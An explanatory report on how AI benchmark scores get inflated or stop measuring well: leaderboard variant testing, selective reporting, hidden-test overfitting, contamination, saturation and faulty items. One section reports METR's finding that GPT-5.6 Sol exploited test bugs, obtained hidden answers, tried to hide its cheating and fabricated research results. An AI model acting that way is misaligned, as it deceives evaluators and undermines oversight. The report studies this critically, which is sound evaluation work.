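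They also submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model, Aya-Vision-8B, without telling LMArena that they were the same. One scored 1069 and the other 1052, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them.

LMArena answered that the identical copies' confidence intervals overlapped, so the gap was ordinary noise. This is true, but a developer that picks the best of many variants benefits from that noise. LMArena also objected to a simulation in which private testing raised scores by 100 points, because the result depended on a spread that the researchers had chosen arbitrarily. The paper also gives inconsistent figures for the gain, about 100 points from ten variants in one passage and about 50 from twenty in another.

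LMArena itself estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking towards zero as new votes arrive. The experiment with identical copies suggests a larger effect with fewer votes. Its intervals extended about 21 points to each side, which implies a standard error of 10.7 points. With that error, the best of ten identical variants would gain about 16 points and the best of 27 about 21 points. These gains are far less than 100 points, but enough to move a model past several rivals.

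The two sides also disagreed about fairness. Singh and colleagues called private testing an undisclosed privilege. LMArena said that it had published its policy in March 2024, that any developer could submit as many variants as capacity allowed, and that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since January 2025. Eight of the paper's 13 authors worked at Cohere or its research laboratory. The paper discloses that the company competes on the leaderboard and that the project grew out of its experience there.

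Singh and colleagues also found that LMArena had almost stopped showing visitors 205 of the 243 models, without telling the developers, although it officially listed only 47 as retired. This can distort the ratings because the old results still count after visitors begin asking different kinds of questions. In a simulation with four models, withdrawing one halfway through changed the final ranking.

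LMArena first responded to the paper by saying that it published scores only for models that developers released. Willison objected that a developer could still test dozens of variants, release the top scorer and keep the other results private. In its longer reply, LMArena promised to label some scores "provisional" until 2,000 votes had come in after the release. This was a meaningful concession because its earlier listings had counted votes from the testing period.

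The site is now called Arena. Its policy dated 30 April, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), treats the score of any model that developers tested anonymously as preliminary until enough new votes arrive. A developer that wants a leaderboard score before release must confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release. A later version, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, keeps both rules and still lets developers test several variants, see the results privately and withdraw variants. New votes correct for luck, but the winning variant may still be the one best tuned to the voters, and the public can't see how many others the developer tried. Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to publish every variant's score and limit how many a developer can test at once.

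### Choosing which scores to report

Developers can choose among tests as well as among versions. If two equally good models take 20 benchmarks and luck alone decides which scores higher on each, there is a 99% chance that each model will lead on at least five. Each company can then publish a table of five wins in which every number is correct. In practice, developers have far more than 20 tests to choose from.

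A developer can also game a test through its choice of settings, as in Google's comparison of Gemini Ultra with GPT-4 on MMLU. Or it can run the test repeatedly and update its published score only when the new one is higher. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) includes this practice in a simulation of the AI market by setting each published score to the highest so far. Under this rule, a model's published score can rise even if the model doesn't change, and it can never fall.

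### What a hidden test gives away

Hiding the questions and answers stops developers from training on them directly, but each score still contains some information about the answers. Suppose a hidden test has 500 yes-or-no questions and somebody submits 101 sheets of random guesses. Each sheet will get about 250 right, some slightly more and others slightly fewer. The submitter reverses every answer on the sheets that scored below half, which raises the average to about 51.8% correct. A majority vote across the sheets will then get about 64% of the questions right.

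The submitter has learned nothing about the subject and would still score 50% on new questions. Developers don't normally submit random guesses, but something similar happens whenever a team tries many small changes and keeps those that raise the hidden-test score, because some of those changes help only on those particular questions.

Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt proposed a defence in *The Ladder* (2015). Their algorithm publishes a new score only if it beats the previous best by more than a fixed step, and rounds the result to a multiple of that step. Otherwise it repeats the old score. With a step of 5 points, it would work like this:

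| Submission | Actual score on the hidden test | Published score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.6% | 70% |
| 2 | 73.4% | 70% |
| 3 | 72.0% | 70% |
| 4 | 76.2% | 75% |
| 5 | 78.8% | 75% |

The developer can't tell from the published scores that its second submission did better than its third, so it can't use that small difference to adjust its next submission. The attack with random sheets would also mostly fail. Once the published score is 50%, a sheet has to score above 55% to change it, and only about one in 90 would do so by luck.

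Blum and Hardt also proved that, with the Ladder and a suitable step, the error of the published best score grows at most with the cube root of log(kn)/n, where n is the number of test items and k is the number of submissions. On an ordinary leaderboard, submissions can push the score away from the truth by an amount that grows with √(k/n). If the number of submissions to a 500-item test rises from 100 to 10,000, √(k/n) becomes ten times as large, while the cube root for the Ladder rises by only about an eighth.

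But the Ladder can hide real progress. The fifth submission in the table may well be better than the fourth, but its developer gets no credit. Blum and Hardt also describe a version that sets the step automatically by checking whether the new submission beats the old one by a statistically significant margin.

The Ladder doesn't help if the developer can see the questions, which is possible when an evaluator tests a model through the developer's servers. It also doesn't stop developers from working out roughly what a test rewards. In the simulation by Dave and colleagues, six companies never see how much weight each benchmark gives to abilities such as reasoning and coding, but they estimate the weights from their scores and invest accordingly. Moving from public to private tests narrowed the gap between scores and customer satisfaction on most benchmarks but widened it on a few. Dave and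 colleagues present these results as hypotheses to investigate because the simulated market is highly simplified.

### Models that satisfy the grader without doing the task

A model can also exploit a test without its developer intending it. This is mainly a problem with agents, because they can run programs and explore the system they work in. When a grader checks only whether the final output passes certain tests, an agent sometimes finds a way to pass them without doing the work. Gao, Schulman and Hilton did not expect such adversarial behaviour in their 2022 experiments because the models were not powerful enough, but they thought later models might be.

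In June 2026, the nonprofit evaluator METR (2026) published its test of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before the model's release. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long people take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. Its suite has more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits bugs in the test environment or uses a strategy the task disallows. Sol sometimes obtained information about the hidden tests or the expected answer instead of solving the problem.

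METR detected cheating more often in Sol than in any public model it had tested with the same basic harness. The estimate therefore depended heavily on how METR scored those attempts, as the figures in Buntz (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record*, show:

| Treatment of detected cheating | Estimated time horizon |
|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours |
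| Count as success | More than 270 hours |

The rule for scoring cheating can determine whether tasks fall within a model's time horizon, which is the task length at which its success rate falls to 50%. Suppose a model makes 20 attempts at long tasks, completing eight honestly, failing four and cheating on eight. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 67% if the evaluator discards those attempts, and 80% if cheating counts as success. These tasks are therefore beyond the model's horizon under the first rule and within it under the other two.

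Counting a cheating attempt as a failure can understate a model's ability, because the model might have been able to solve the task honestly. Counting it as a success gives the model credit for work it didn't do. Buntz reports that discarding such attempts removed the data for several of the longest tasks, leaving a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR did not consider any of the three resulting figures a robust measurement. It still concluded that Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research work and did not reach OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement.

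Even the count of cheating attempts is uncertain. METR could score only the cheating it detected, and The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* reports that the model also tried to hide what it had done. METR notes that the prompts in the harness may affect how often a model cheats, so the rate might differ in ordinary use. OpenAI's communications and legal staff also had to approve METR's post, though OpenAI's system card acknowledges that the model sometimes cheated on tasks and fabricated research results. In November 2026, METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reported that the abilities most relevant to AI research were also "getting harder to measure".

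## How much of the progress on popular benchmarks is real?

Some of the points on a popular benchmark come from contamination, tuning or selective reporting. Researchers estimate how many in three ways. They write a new test using the original method and check whether scores fall. They compare a model's results on items from before and after its training cutoff, the date its training data ends. They also compare scores on tests that developers optimise for with scores on tests that developers ignore.

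A score can be wrong about a model's level or about its rank. Since a score M is the ability G plus an error ξ, the gap between models A and B is:

M_A − M_B = (G_A − G_B) + (ξ_A − ξ_B)

Suppose model A is really 6 points better than model B. If contamination adds 10 points to both scores, both are too high, but A still leads by 6. If it adds 10 points only to B's score, B appears to lead by 4. Similarly, if contamination inflates scores by the same amount every year, the measured yearly gain is still correct, but if the inflation grows, the increase is mistaken for progress.

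### Writing the test again

By 2019, researchers had been tuning their systems on the same public ImageNet photographs for most of a decade. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), by Benjamin Recht and colleagues, tested models on new photographs, collected by following the original procedure as closely as possible. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points, but the ranking hardly changed, and a model that was one point ahead on the old photographs was usually slightly more than a point ahead on the new ones. If tuning to the old test had caused the fall, the most heavily tuned models should have lost the most. Recht and colleagues concluded instead that the new photographs were slightly harder.

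They also made a version from photographs that at least 70% of online workers had matched to the label. The top eleven models lost only 0.5 to 0.8 points on this version when allowed five guesses, and none moved by more than one place (a rank correlation of 0.96). The larger drop was measured with a single guess, which is stricter, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. Still, a small change in how researchers select photographs can change models' scores considerably while barely changing their ranking.

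Language models can memorise test questions from the internet. In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024), Hugh Zhang and colleagues wrote GSM1k, a new set of word problems that matched GSM8K in difficulty and length of solution. Some models' accuracy was up to 8% lower on GSM1k than on GSM8K, and several model families did worse at almost every size. Models that were more likely to generate GSM8K's text tended to have larger drops, which suggests that contamination was one cause. The leading models of the time did about as well on both sets, and even the most overfitted models could solve many of the new problems.

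Such uneven losses can change a ranking. A model that drops 8 points falls behind one that drops none if its lead was less than 8 points. In 2024, GSM8K scores were therefore fairly accurate for the best models but less reliable for ranking the models below them.

The most recent comparison of this kind uses altered tasks instead of new ones. Lo and Lo made MaxxBench by changing the requirements or starting code of 89 tasks from a coding test called DeepSWE, for example by requiring lowercase file names. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026), a paper from November, repeated the comparison with two current models:

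| Model | Original tasks | Altered tasks | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K3.1-Pro | 83.8% | 68.0% | 15.8 points |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 75.8% | 62.5% | 13.3 points |

Kimi stayed ahead, but two models are too few to test a ranking. With 89 tasks, the standard error of each altered score is also about 5 points. The scores may have fallen because the models had learned the original tasks, or because the changes made the tasks harder. Timing human programmers on both versions would help settle this.

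The same paper has a striking case of a changed ranking. It concerns base models, which are language models before the further training that turns them into assistants. The researchers let four of them keep writing after they had answered a test question. Some went on to produce other questions from the same test, complete with the official answers. The researchers then recalculated each model's average over 20 benchmarks, marking every leaked question wrong:

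| Base model | Reported average | Average with leaked questions marked wrong |
|---|---|---|
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 85.17 | 68.55 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 80.01 | 75.03 |
| Hy3-preview | 79.86 | 78.55 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 77.95 | 76.48 |

After the adjustment, ERNIE falls from first to last. But the adjustment is harsh, because a model might have solved some leaked questions without having seen them. On HumanEval, ERNIE drops from 100 to 3.66, which is surely too low for a modern model on short programming problems. If the check caught every leak, each model's average without leakage lies between its figures in the two columns. ERNIE would still lead if, without the leak, all four models could have solved more than about two-thirds of the leaked questions they got right. The leak makes the 85.17 score unreliable, and the models' true order is still unknown.

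### Items from before and after the cutoff

LiveCodeBench, a test made of programming contest problems, records when each problem came out. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, used 1,055 of these problems to test whether a model's success rate drops suddenly at its training cutoff. Relative to models with 2025 cutoffs, GPT-4o's success rate fell by 9.0 points at its own cutoff in October 2023, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fell by 9.5 points at its cutoff in April 2024. Neither model showed a significant drop at any of the other five dates tested.

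Researchers can no longer do this with the newest models. On 1 September 2026, Vals AI's *LiveCodeBench* (2026) listed Claude Fable 5.1 first with 90.5%, Claude Fable 5 second with 89.8% and Gemini 3.8 Flash third with 89.5%. But its 1,055 problems all date from April 2025 or earlier, before the June 2026 cutoff that *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026) gives for Anthropic's current models. Even a test whose maintainers kept adding new problems would have only a few months' worth from after such a recent cutoff. *Beyond Passing Tests* found no stated cutoff for DeepSeek, Qwen, Z.ai or Moonshot, so an evaluator would have to estimate one first.

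Models may also have seen the bug fixes in SWE-bench Verified during training. *BenchChecker* (2026) notes that most of the fixes in it and in a related test, Multi-SWE-bench, date from before 2023, while nearly all leading models have training cutoffs in 2024 or later. Because dates alone can't separate the fixes a model has seen from those it hasn't, the paper estimates item by item which ones each model had probably seen. Closed models did significantly worse on the rest.

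Another option is to keep collecting new tasks. *SWE-rebench* describes an automated system that takes tasks from GitHub, the site where programmers share code and report bugs. Five models appear in AI-Radar's *SWE-rebench*, a summary of the February 2026 round, and in AI-Radar's earlier summary for January:

| Model | January, 48 tasks | February, 57 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 51.7% | 65.3% |
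| GPT-5.2 (medium effort) | 51.0% | 64.4% |
| GLM-5 | 42.1% | 62.8% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | 40.0% | 54.4% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 39.6% | 54.6% |

The leading models were scoring around 80% on SWE-bench Verified at the time, according to AI Productivity's *SWE-rebench February Results*. The 15-point gap between 80% and 65% may not all be due to contamination, because Opus 4.6's score on fresh tasks moved by almost as much in a single month, when the maintainers changed the tasks and dropped a limit of 80 steps per attempt. The order of the five models barely changed, although 57 tasks give a standard error of about 6 points, far too large to separate the top three.

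### Why a fall after the cutoff is not proof

Even without contamination, a model may do worse on recent items because it knows less about recent events. *LiveMedBench* (2026), which tests models on dated medical cases, found that 32 of 38 models scored lower on cases from after their cutoff than on the full set. It attributes the drop to both contamination and outdated knowledge, since a model can't know about a treatment that doctors adopted after its training ended.

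Zhang and Stadie isolated this effect with forecasting questions, such as whether a country would enter a recession by a given date. They tested five leading models only on questions whose outcomes became known after each model's cutoff, so no model could have memorised an answer. Four of the five still did significantly better on the earlier questions, so the standard before-and-after check would have wrongly flagged those four as contaminated.

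They also proved that more data of the same kind can't solve the problem. They measure a forecast by its squared error, which is 0 for a perfect forecast and 1 for a completely wrong one. For questions from before the cutoff, with m as the measured error, m₀ as the error the model would have made honestly and L as the benefit from leaked answers:

m = m₀ − L

An evaluator observes only m. If m is 0.15, m₀ could be anything from 0.15 to 1, so L could be anything from 0 to 0.85. Equal scores before and after the cutoff don't prove a test is clean either, because leaked answers could be hiding a difference in what the scores would be without them.

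To estimate L, an evaluator needs outside information. One source is the exact cutoff date. Legitimate knowledge should fade gradually, so a sudden jump in error at the cutoff suggests leakage. Another source is a control model that saw none of the answers but whose knowledge fades at the same rate. If the suspect model's score falls by 15 points after the cutoff and the control's falls by 6 on the same questions, leakage accounts for the other 9 points. The control has to be a good match. When Zhang and Stadie used the much weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo as the control, the estimated leakage went up.

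A test of the jump method used two models, only one of which had known leakage. Both trained on the same documents about forecasting questions, but only that model's documents included the outcomes. Its error jumped by 0.052, compared with 0.012 for the other model. But the true average benefit from the leaked outcomes was only 0.024, so a jump is better evidence that leakage exists than of how large it is.

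Even partial memory of an outcome can greatly inflate a model's score. If a model with no memory of the outcome gives an event a 50% chance and the event happens, its squared error is 0.25. If a vague memory moves the forecast halfway to certainty, to 75%, the error falls by three-quarters, to 0.0625. Zhang and Stadie reanalysed an experiment in which researchers had put benchmark documents into a model's training data. One copy raised accuracy by about 1 point, 16 copies by about 21 points and 256 copies by about 40 points.

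Among the recent models tested, only GPT-5.5 showed a clear jump, at its December 2025 cutoff. The jump was 0.078 on the squared-error scale (95% interval 0.057 to 0.124) when GPT-5.5 was compared with forecasts that related models made before the outcomes were known. When it was compared with other companies' models instead, the jump was 0.034 and not significant, and GPT-5.4, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Kimi-K2.6 showed no significant jump at their own cutoffs. Those tests could reliably detect only effects of about 0.05 to 0.11 or more, so they could have missed smaller leaks. The GPT-5.5 result also concerns forecasting and may not apply to code.

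Exposure to answers in training can also distort rankings, because a model with a later cutoff may have seen more of them. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) ranked models on 208 forecasting questions and again on 94 clean ones, and the two rankings correlated at only 0.53. Some of the difference is probably noise from the small number of questions, and some may reflect legitimate knowledge of recent events. Still, the correlation is much weaker than the one Recht and colleagues found for ImageNet.

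### Tests that developers report and tests they don't

If developers optimise for particular tests, or publish scores only where their models do well, models should look better on those tests than elsewhere. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, tested this with a statistical method that puts results from different benchmarks on a common scale. They counted a benchmark as "optimized-for" if any of eight large developers had ever publicly reported a score on it. The other benchmarks were mostly newer and harder, so they compared only benchmarks from 2024 or later, nine of them optimised-for and ten not.

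They estimated each model's capability separately from the two groups, including one benchmark in both as an anchor to put the estimates on the same scale. They repeated the analysis with different anchors and report using 20, although the groups of nine and ten benchmarks add up to 19. On average, a model's estimated capability was 0.12 units higher on the optimised-for benchmarks. The best models were improving by 0.55 units a year, so the gap equals two to three months of progress.

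For each anchor, Ho and colleagues then split the other benchmarks into two random groups, measured the gap between them, and repeated this 100 times. The p-values ranged from 0.10 to 0.37 and averaged 0.22, so on average about one random split in five gave a gap at least as large as the real one. All the p-values were above the usual threshold of 0.05, so the real gaps are not significant evidence that developers optimised for tests or reported them selectively.

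This result doesn't rule out gaming, because 19 benchmarks are too few to detect anything but a large effect. If the random gaps roughly follow a normal distribution around zero, a gap of 0.12 with a two-sided p-value of 0.22 implies a standard error of about 0.10. Zhang and Stadie consider an effect reliably detectable at 2.8 standard errors, which is about 0.27 units here, or half a year of progress. Developers could have gained several months of apparent progress by gaming benchmarks and still produced a similar result. Repeating the test with 20 anchors doesn't help much, because every repetition uses largely the same data.

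The grouping is also crude. A developer may report a score once without having trained for that test, or train on tasks that resemble a test it never reports. Either would shrink the measured gap. An average over all models can also hide a few extreme cases. If a tenth of the models had gained 1.2 units by gaming, more than the distance from GPT-4 to GPT-5, and the rest had gained nothing, the average would still be 0.12.

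A significant gap would have been ambiguous as well. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, a test that involves images. They take this as weak evidence that Anthropic concentrates on code. A company that trains its models to program well will score higher on coding tests, and that gain is real. (Google DeepMind, one of the eight developers, paid for the study, and two of its five authors work there.)

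The result is evidence against the view that most of the recent rise in scores comes from gaming. If gaming were the main cause, scores on the reported benchmarks should have risen much more than scores on the others. But this reasoning applies only to gains specific to the reported benchmarks, because inflation that affected both groups equally would not show up in the comparison.

### When the level matters and when the ranking does

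A company choosing between two coding models mostly needs to know which is better, so inflation that affects both equally does little harm. But if it wants to let a model fix bugs without supervision, it needs to know how often the model succeeds. When Kimi-K3.1-Pro's score fell from 83.8% to 68.0% on altered tasks, its failure rate doubled from 16% to 32%. At that rate, somebody would have to find and repair twice as many faulty fixes.

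Whether inflated scores undermine a research claim depends on the claim. A researcher who wants to show that one training method is better than another can often make a fair comparison by applying both to the same base model. But if the base model has memorised most of the test, as ERNIE-5.5-Flash had with 80% of GSM8K, the higher-scoring method may only be better at bringing out memorised answers. A claim that a model matches human experts requires the score itself to be accurate. A claim about the speed of progress requires inflation to have stayed roughly constant. Recht and colleagues' results support this for ImageNet, but nobody has shown it for current coding tests.

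Only a model's absolute score matters for a safety threshold, because even the weakest of five models can be dangerous. Contamination in a test of dangerous abilities inflates the score, so it may trigger safeguards too early, which is usually a less serious mistake than triggering them too late. Tests of safe behaviour carry the opposite risk, because a model that has learned to refuse the exact requests in a public test will look safer than it is, and a developer may release it with too little protection. Evaluators can reduce that risk by writing new requests for each assessment, though this makes scores harder to compare across assessments.

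## How can one tell that a benchmark has stopped measuring well?

A benchmark can stop measuring well even if nobody games it and no answers leak. As models improve, the top scores on its leaderboard bunch together until their order is largely due to chance. Weak models fail mostly on questions that are too hard for them, but the best models increasingly fail on faulty questions, which have a wrong stored answer or a grader that rejects good work. Faulty questions add to the bunching because they cap the score, and strong models end up just below the cap.

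### The saturation index

The field had no agreed measure of saturation, so Akhtar and colleagues proposed one and applied it to their sample of 60 benchmarks. Their saturation index runs from 0 to 1 and compares the score gap between the first- and fifth-ranked models with the gap that chance could produce.

The calculation uses the ordinary standard error of a score, with m standing for the number of items. If two scores are independent, the variance of the gap between them is the sum of their variances. With s₁ as the top score and s₅ as the fifth:

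standard error of the gap = √( s₁(1 − s₁)/m + s₅(1 − s₅)/m )

R = (s₁ − s₅) / standard error of the gap

saturation index = exp(−R²)

Equal scores give an R of 0 and an index of 1. The index drops quickly as the gap widens, to 0.37 at one standard error and 0.02 at two. Akhtar and colleagues call an index of 0.9 or more very high, 0.7 to 0.9 high, 0.3 to 0.7 moderate, 0.01 to 0.3 low, and anything below that very low.

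The unusual step is the choice of m. Akhtar and colleagues don't use the real number of items, n, but its square root. Suppose the leader scores 80.9% on a 500-item test and the fifth model scores 79.0%:

| | m = √500, about 22.4 | m = 500 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard error of the gap | 12.0 points | 2.5 points |
| R | 0.16 | 0.75 |
| Saturation index | 0.975 | 0.569 |
| Label | Very high | Moderate |

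Both columns show the same scores, but the first label suggests that the test no longer measures well, while the second suggests that it is still somewhat useful.

### How much the sample size matters

R² is proportional to m, so replacing √n with n multiplies R² by √n. The index with the full n is therefore the published index raised to the power √n. In the invented case, 0.975 to the power 22.4 is 0.57. Applying the same rule to five benchmarks for which Akhtar and colleagues give full details produces the last column here:

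| Benchmark | Items | Gap between first and fifth | Index with √n | Index with n |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench (regularly updated questions) | 1,000 | 1.1 points | 0.99 | 0.70 |
| MATH-500 (competition problems) | 500 | 1.0 points | 0.92 | 0.14 |
| LiveCodeBench | 1,000 | 3.9 points | 0.77 | Below 0.01 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 817 | 6.7 points | 0.55 | Below 0.01 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 2,500 | 11.4 points | 0.22 | Below 0.01 |

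Akhtar and colleagues chose the square root of the number of items because their benchmarks range from a few dozen items to several hundred thousand. With the full number, the largest tests would have such small standard errors that almost any gap would look decisive. But a large test can detect smaller differences, and taking the square root removes much of that advantage. Some discount makes sense because items are often related. On the reading test DROP, Miller found the standard error to be three times the naive one, which makes the 9,622 questions equivalent to about 1,070 independent ones, while taking the square root counts them as only 98.

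The full n doesn't suit these labels either. On MATH-500, the leader is five questions ahead of the fifth model, or 1.4 ordinary standard errors, which is too small a gap to show that it is better. Yet the index with the full n is 0.14, which counts as low saturation. The formula also doesn't account for the first and fifth models being chosen by their scores. If five equally good models took separate tests, luck alone would put the best about 1.6 standard errors ahead of the worst on average. With the full n, a gap of that size gives an index of about 0.07, even though the models don't differ in ability.

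The index is therefore better for comparing benchmarks than for judging a single one. When Akhtar and colleagues switched from √n to n, the ranking of the 60 benchmarks stayed similar, with a correlation of 0.92, but only 11 (18.3%) kept the same label. They say that most label changes across their checks were to a neighbouring label, but three of the five benchmarks in the table above move by at least two. Comparing two models' answers question by question is a better way to tell whether a particular test still separates them.

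### What the 60 benchmarks showed

By the published index, 29 of the 60 benchmarks had high or very high saturation, including 14 rated very high. Using the full n could only reduce these counts, because it lowers every index that isn't exactly 1.

Akhtar and colleagues then looked for features that might explain the differences. In a regression that included all of them, a benchmark's age and its number of items were the most consistent predictors. The number of items predicts the index partly because it appears in the formula. If the invented test had 50,000 items instead of 500, its index would fall from 0.975 to 0.78 with the same scores. Writing more questions is still good advice, but the statistics of sampling are enough to show that.

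The evidence that older benchmarks are more saturated is weaker than age's place in the regression suggests. Among benchmarks less than two years old, 42.9% were highly saturated, compared with 54.5% of those more than five years old. The average index was 0.51 in the youngest group, 0.52 in the middle group and 0.60 in the oldest. This trend was not statistically significant, and in a group of 20 benchmarks the gap between the two percentages would be only two or three benchmarks. Ulurmak and Kurban reasonably call it "suggestive rather than evidence of a benchmark-aging law". The true effect could also be larger, because Akhtar and colleagues left out benchmarks without reasonably current leaderboards, which probably excluded old tests that everybody dropped after they saturated.

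Akhtar and colleagues found that keeping test sets private appeared to make no difference to saturation, and they conclude that benchmark makers should not rely on secrecy alone. But only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, so the study had little chance of detecting a benefit. Even if all four had been among the 31 less saturated benchmarks, that result would have missed the usual 5% significance threshold, because four benchmarks picked at random would all fall in that group about 6% of the time. There is also little reason to expect much from secrecy here, because hiding the questions protects against leaks, but models can still improve enough to answer questions they haven't seen, and their scores then bunch together anyway.

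Several other features showed no clear link to saturation. Multiple-choice tests were about as saturated as tests with free answers, and tests built from templates did not differ significantly from the rest. Multilingual tests looked less saturated than English-only ones, but they were 16 months younger on average. Tests written by experts held up better than others of similar age. One example given was ARC-AGI, but that example is now out of date because ARC Prize has recorded a score of 97.5% for Claude Opus 5 on the first version of ARC-AGI.

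### Bunching below the ceiling

Akhtar and colleagues distinguish saturation from stagnation. In both cases the top models have similar scores, but those scores are near the best achievable on a saturated benchmark and well below it on a stagnant one. A stagnant benchmark therefore can't separate today's models but might separate later ones trained with better methods.

The index can't tell these cases apart because it has no independent estimate of the ceiling. It uses the highest score so far instead, so the leader is always at the ceiling. LiveBench has the highest index of the five in the table, but its leaders score only about 79%. Akhtar and colleagues call this stagnation based on the scores, not the index.

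A benchmark's ceiling may also be below 100% for every possible model. Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, applied the saturation index to different types of task and compared the top scores. Mathematics tests with high saturation all had nearly perfect top scores. Most writing tests bunched well below the maximum, as did Natural Questions and QuAC, two question-answering tests that Majumdar considers ambiguous. The proposed explanation is that the prompt in such tasks doesn't contain enough information to settle the answer. Majumdar defines the ceiling as:

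reliability ceiling = I(X; Y) / H(Y)

H(Y) is the uncertainty about the answer before anyone sees the prompt, and I(X; Y) is how much of it the prompt removes. Suppose eight politicians are equally likely to be the answer, which is 3 bits of uncertainty. The prompt asks who won a certain country's election but doesn't give the year, which leaves two equally likely names, or 1 bit. The prompt has removed two of the three bits, so the ceiling is two-thirds. This is a share of information, not a test score, and the best possible guesser would be right half the time. Adding the year would raise the ceiling to 1, but no added fact would settle a question such as which of two poems is better.

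Majumdar's pattern fits this theory but doesn't prove it, because there are other possible explanations. Evaluators often use a language model to mark writing, and that model may rarely give full marks. Today's models may also share a weakness that a later one will overcome. Deciding between these explanations requires evidence from outside the leaderboard, such as how often human experts agree on the answers.

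Saturation is good news if the test is valid and the models have mastered the task. Researchers can then move on to something harder, and developers can keep the old test to check that new versions haven't lost the skill. A high score alone doesn't establish mastery. The five leading models on MATH-500 scored between 98.2% and 99.2%, but Akhtar and colleagues also recorded contamination as a known problem with that test. Testing the models on new problems of the same kind would show how much of the score is skill. Saturation is a problem when the leading models still differ in ways that matter to users and the test is too small, too narrow or too faulty to detect the difference.

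### Errors in MMLU and the ceiling they impose

Faulty questions are common even in the best-known tests. For *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024), Gema, Leang and colleagues checked 5,700 questions by hand, 100 from each of MMLU's 57 subjects. They estimated that 6.49% of the test's questions contained an error. Some had the wrong answer marked as correct, some had no correct option or several, and others were too unclear to answer. Error rates varied widely by subject, and 57% of the virology questions they checked had an error.

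Let e be the share of faulty questions and g the share of those for which a fully competent model would still get credit. The highest score it can earn honestly is:

ceiling = 1 − e(1 − g)

A model that never gets credit for MMLU's faulty questions can score at most 93.5%. If it gets credit for a quarter of them, as it would on average by guessing among four options, the maximum is 95.1%. The true maximum may be higher still, because a badly worded question can still be listed with the right answer in the answer key.

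For virology, the same two assumptions give ceilings of 43% and 57%. A low virology score is therefore weak evidence of how much a model knows about viruses, and the problem is not visible in the average over 57 subjects.

The errors matter more as models improve. This table takes four MMLU scores from the benchmark's rise and assumes that every faulty question counts against the model:

| Model | MMLU score | Failures that the test's errors could explain |
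|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 43.9% | 12% |
| Chinchilla | 67.5% | 20% |
| GPT-4 | 86.4% | 48% |
| Gemini Ultra | 90.0% | 65% |

Errors in MMLU's questions mattered little when testing GPT-3, because nearly nine in ten of its wrong answers were real mistakes. By the time Google was advertising a model that scored 90%, faulty questions may have accounted for up to two-thirds of the remaining failures. A researcher who studied those failures to find out what the model couldn't do would have spent much of the time reading bad questions.

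Faulty questions also make the leading models look more alike. Suppose two models score 90% and 92%, and all their points come from the 93.51% of questions that are sound. Dividing by 0.9351 gives success rates of 96.2% and 98.4% on those questions. The first model therefore fails on 3.8% of them, more than twice the second model's 1.6%. The raw failure rates of 10% and 8% make the difference in reliability look slight.

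### An automatic search for faulty tasks

A person with the right knowledge can check a multiple-choice question in a few minutes. An agent task is much harder to check because it can include a whole software environment and a program that grades the result. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (Wang, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) presents the Auto Benchmark Audit, a two-stage system that uses AI agents to do the checking.

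An evidence collector first takes a benchmark's name and web address, downloads the files, and writes a list in a standard format of what belongs to each task. An auditor, which was Claude Opus 4.7 in the main study, then opens those files and looks for three kinds of problem:

- **Instruction.** The prompt leaves out or misstates something the model needs. In one task from Terminal-Bench 2, a set of 89 command-line jobs, the agent must set up an emulator that other programs can control. The grader looks for the connection at one exact file path, which the prompt never mentions.
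- **Environment.** The task requires something that isn't there, such as a program that nobody installed.
- **Evaluation.** The stored answer is wrong, or the grader is too strict or too lenient. One question in MMMU-Pro, a test with images, shows Fra Angelico's *Annunciation* and asks what sort of building it was made for. The stored answer is a royal palace, but the fresco was made for a convent.

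The auditor rates each problem as minor or major by imagining that five experienced developers receive only the prompt. The problem is minor if most of them could work out what the grader requires, perhaps after some investigation, and major if no amount of expertise would help. The auditor does not count difficulty as a problem if the task is clear. For every finding, the auditor must cite the file that supports it and suggest a fix.

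In static mode, the auditor reads only the task's files. In trajectory mode, it also reads records of agents attempting the task, which can reveal faults that appear only when the software runs.

Wang and colleagues ran the static audit on 168 benchmarks. Some came from the release reports of five recent models, and the rest from papers accepted by the benchmark track of NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine learning conference. Of 34,285 tasks, 25.7% had at least one major problem and another 15.1% had only minor ones.

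| Field | Benchmarks | Tasks with a major problem |
|---|---|---|
| Safety and alignment | 22 | 42.2% |
| Medical | 17 | 41.5% |
| Professional work | 8 | 38.4% |
| Science | 15 | 25.7% |
| Images and text | 37 | 24.7% |
| Agents and tool use | 23 | 20.6% |
| Retrieval and search | 8 | 17.1% |
| Coding | 24 | 14.1% |
| Mathematics | 14 | 13.2% |

Mathematics benchmarks do best, probably because most answers are numbers that a program can compare. In safety benchmarks, about half of the problems were in the evaluation, which often relies on a language model or a long marking scheme.

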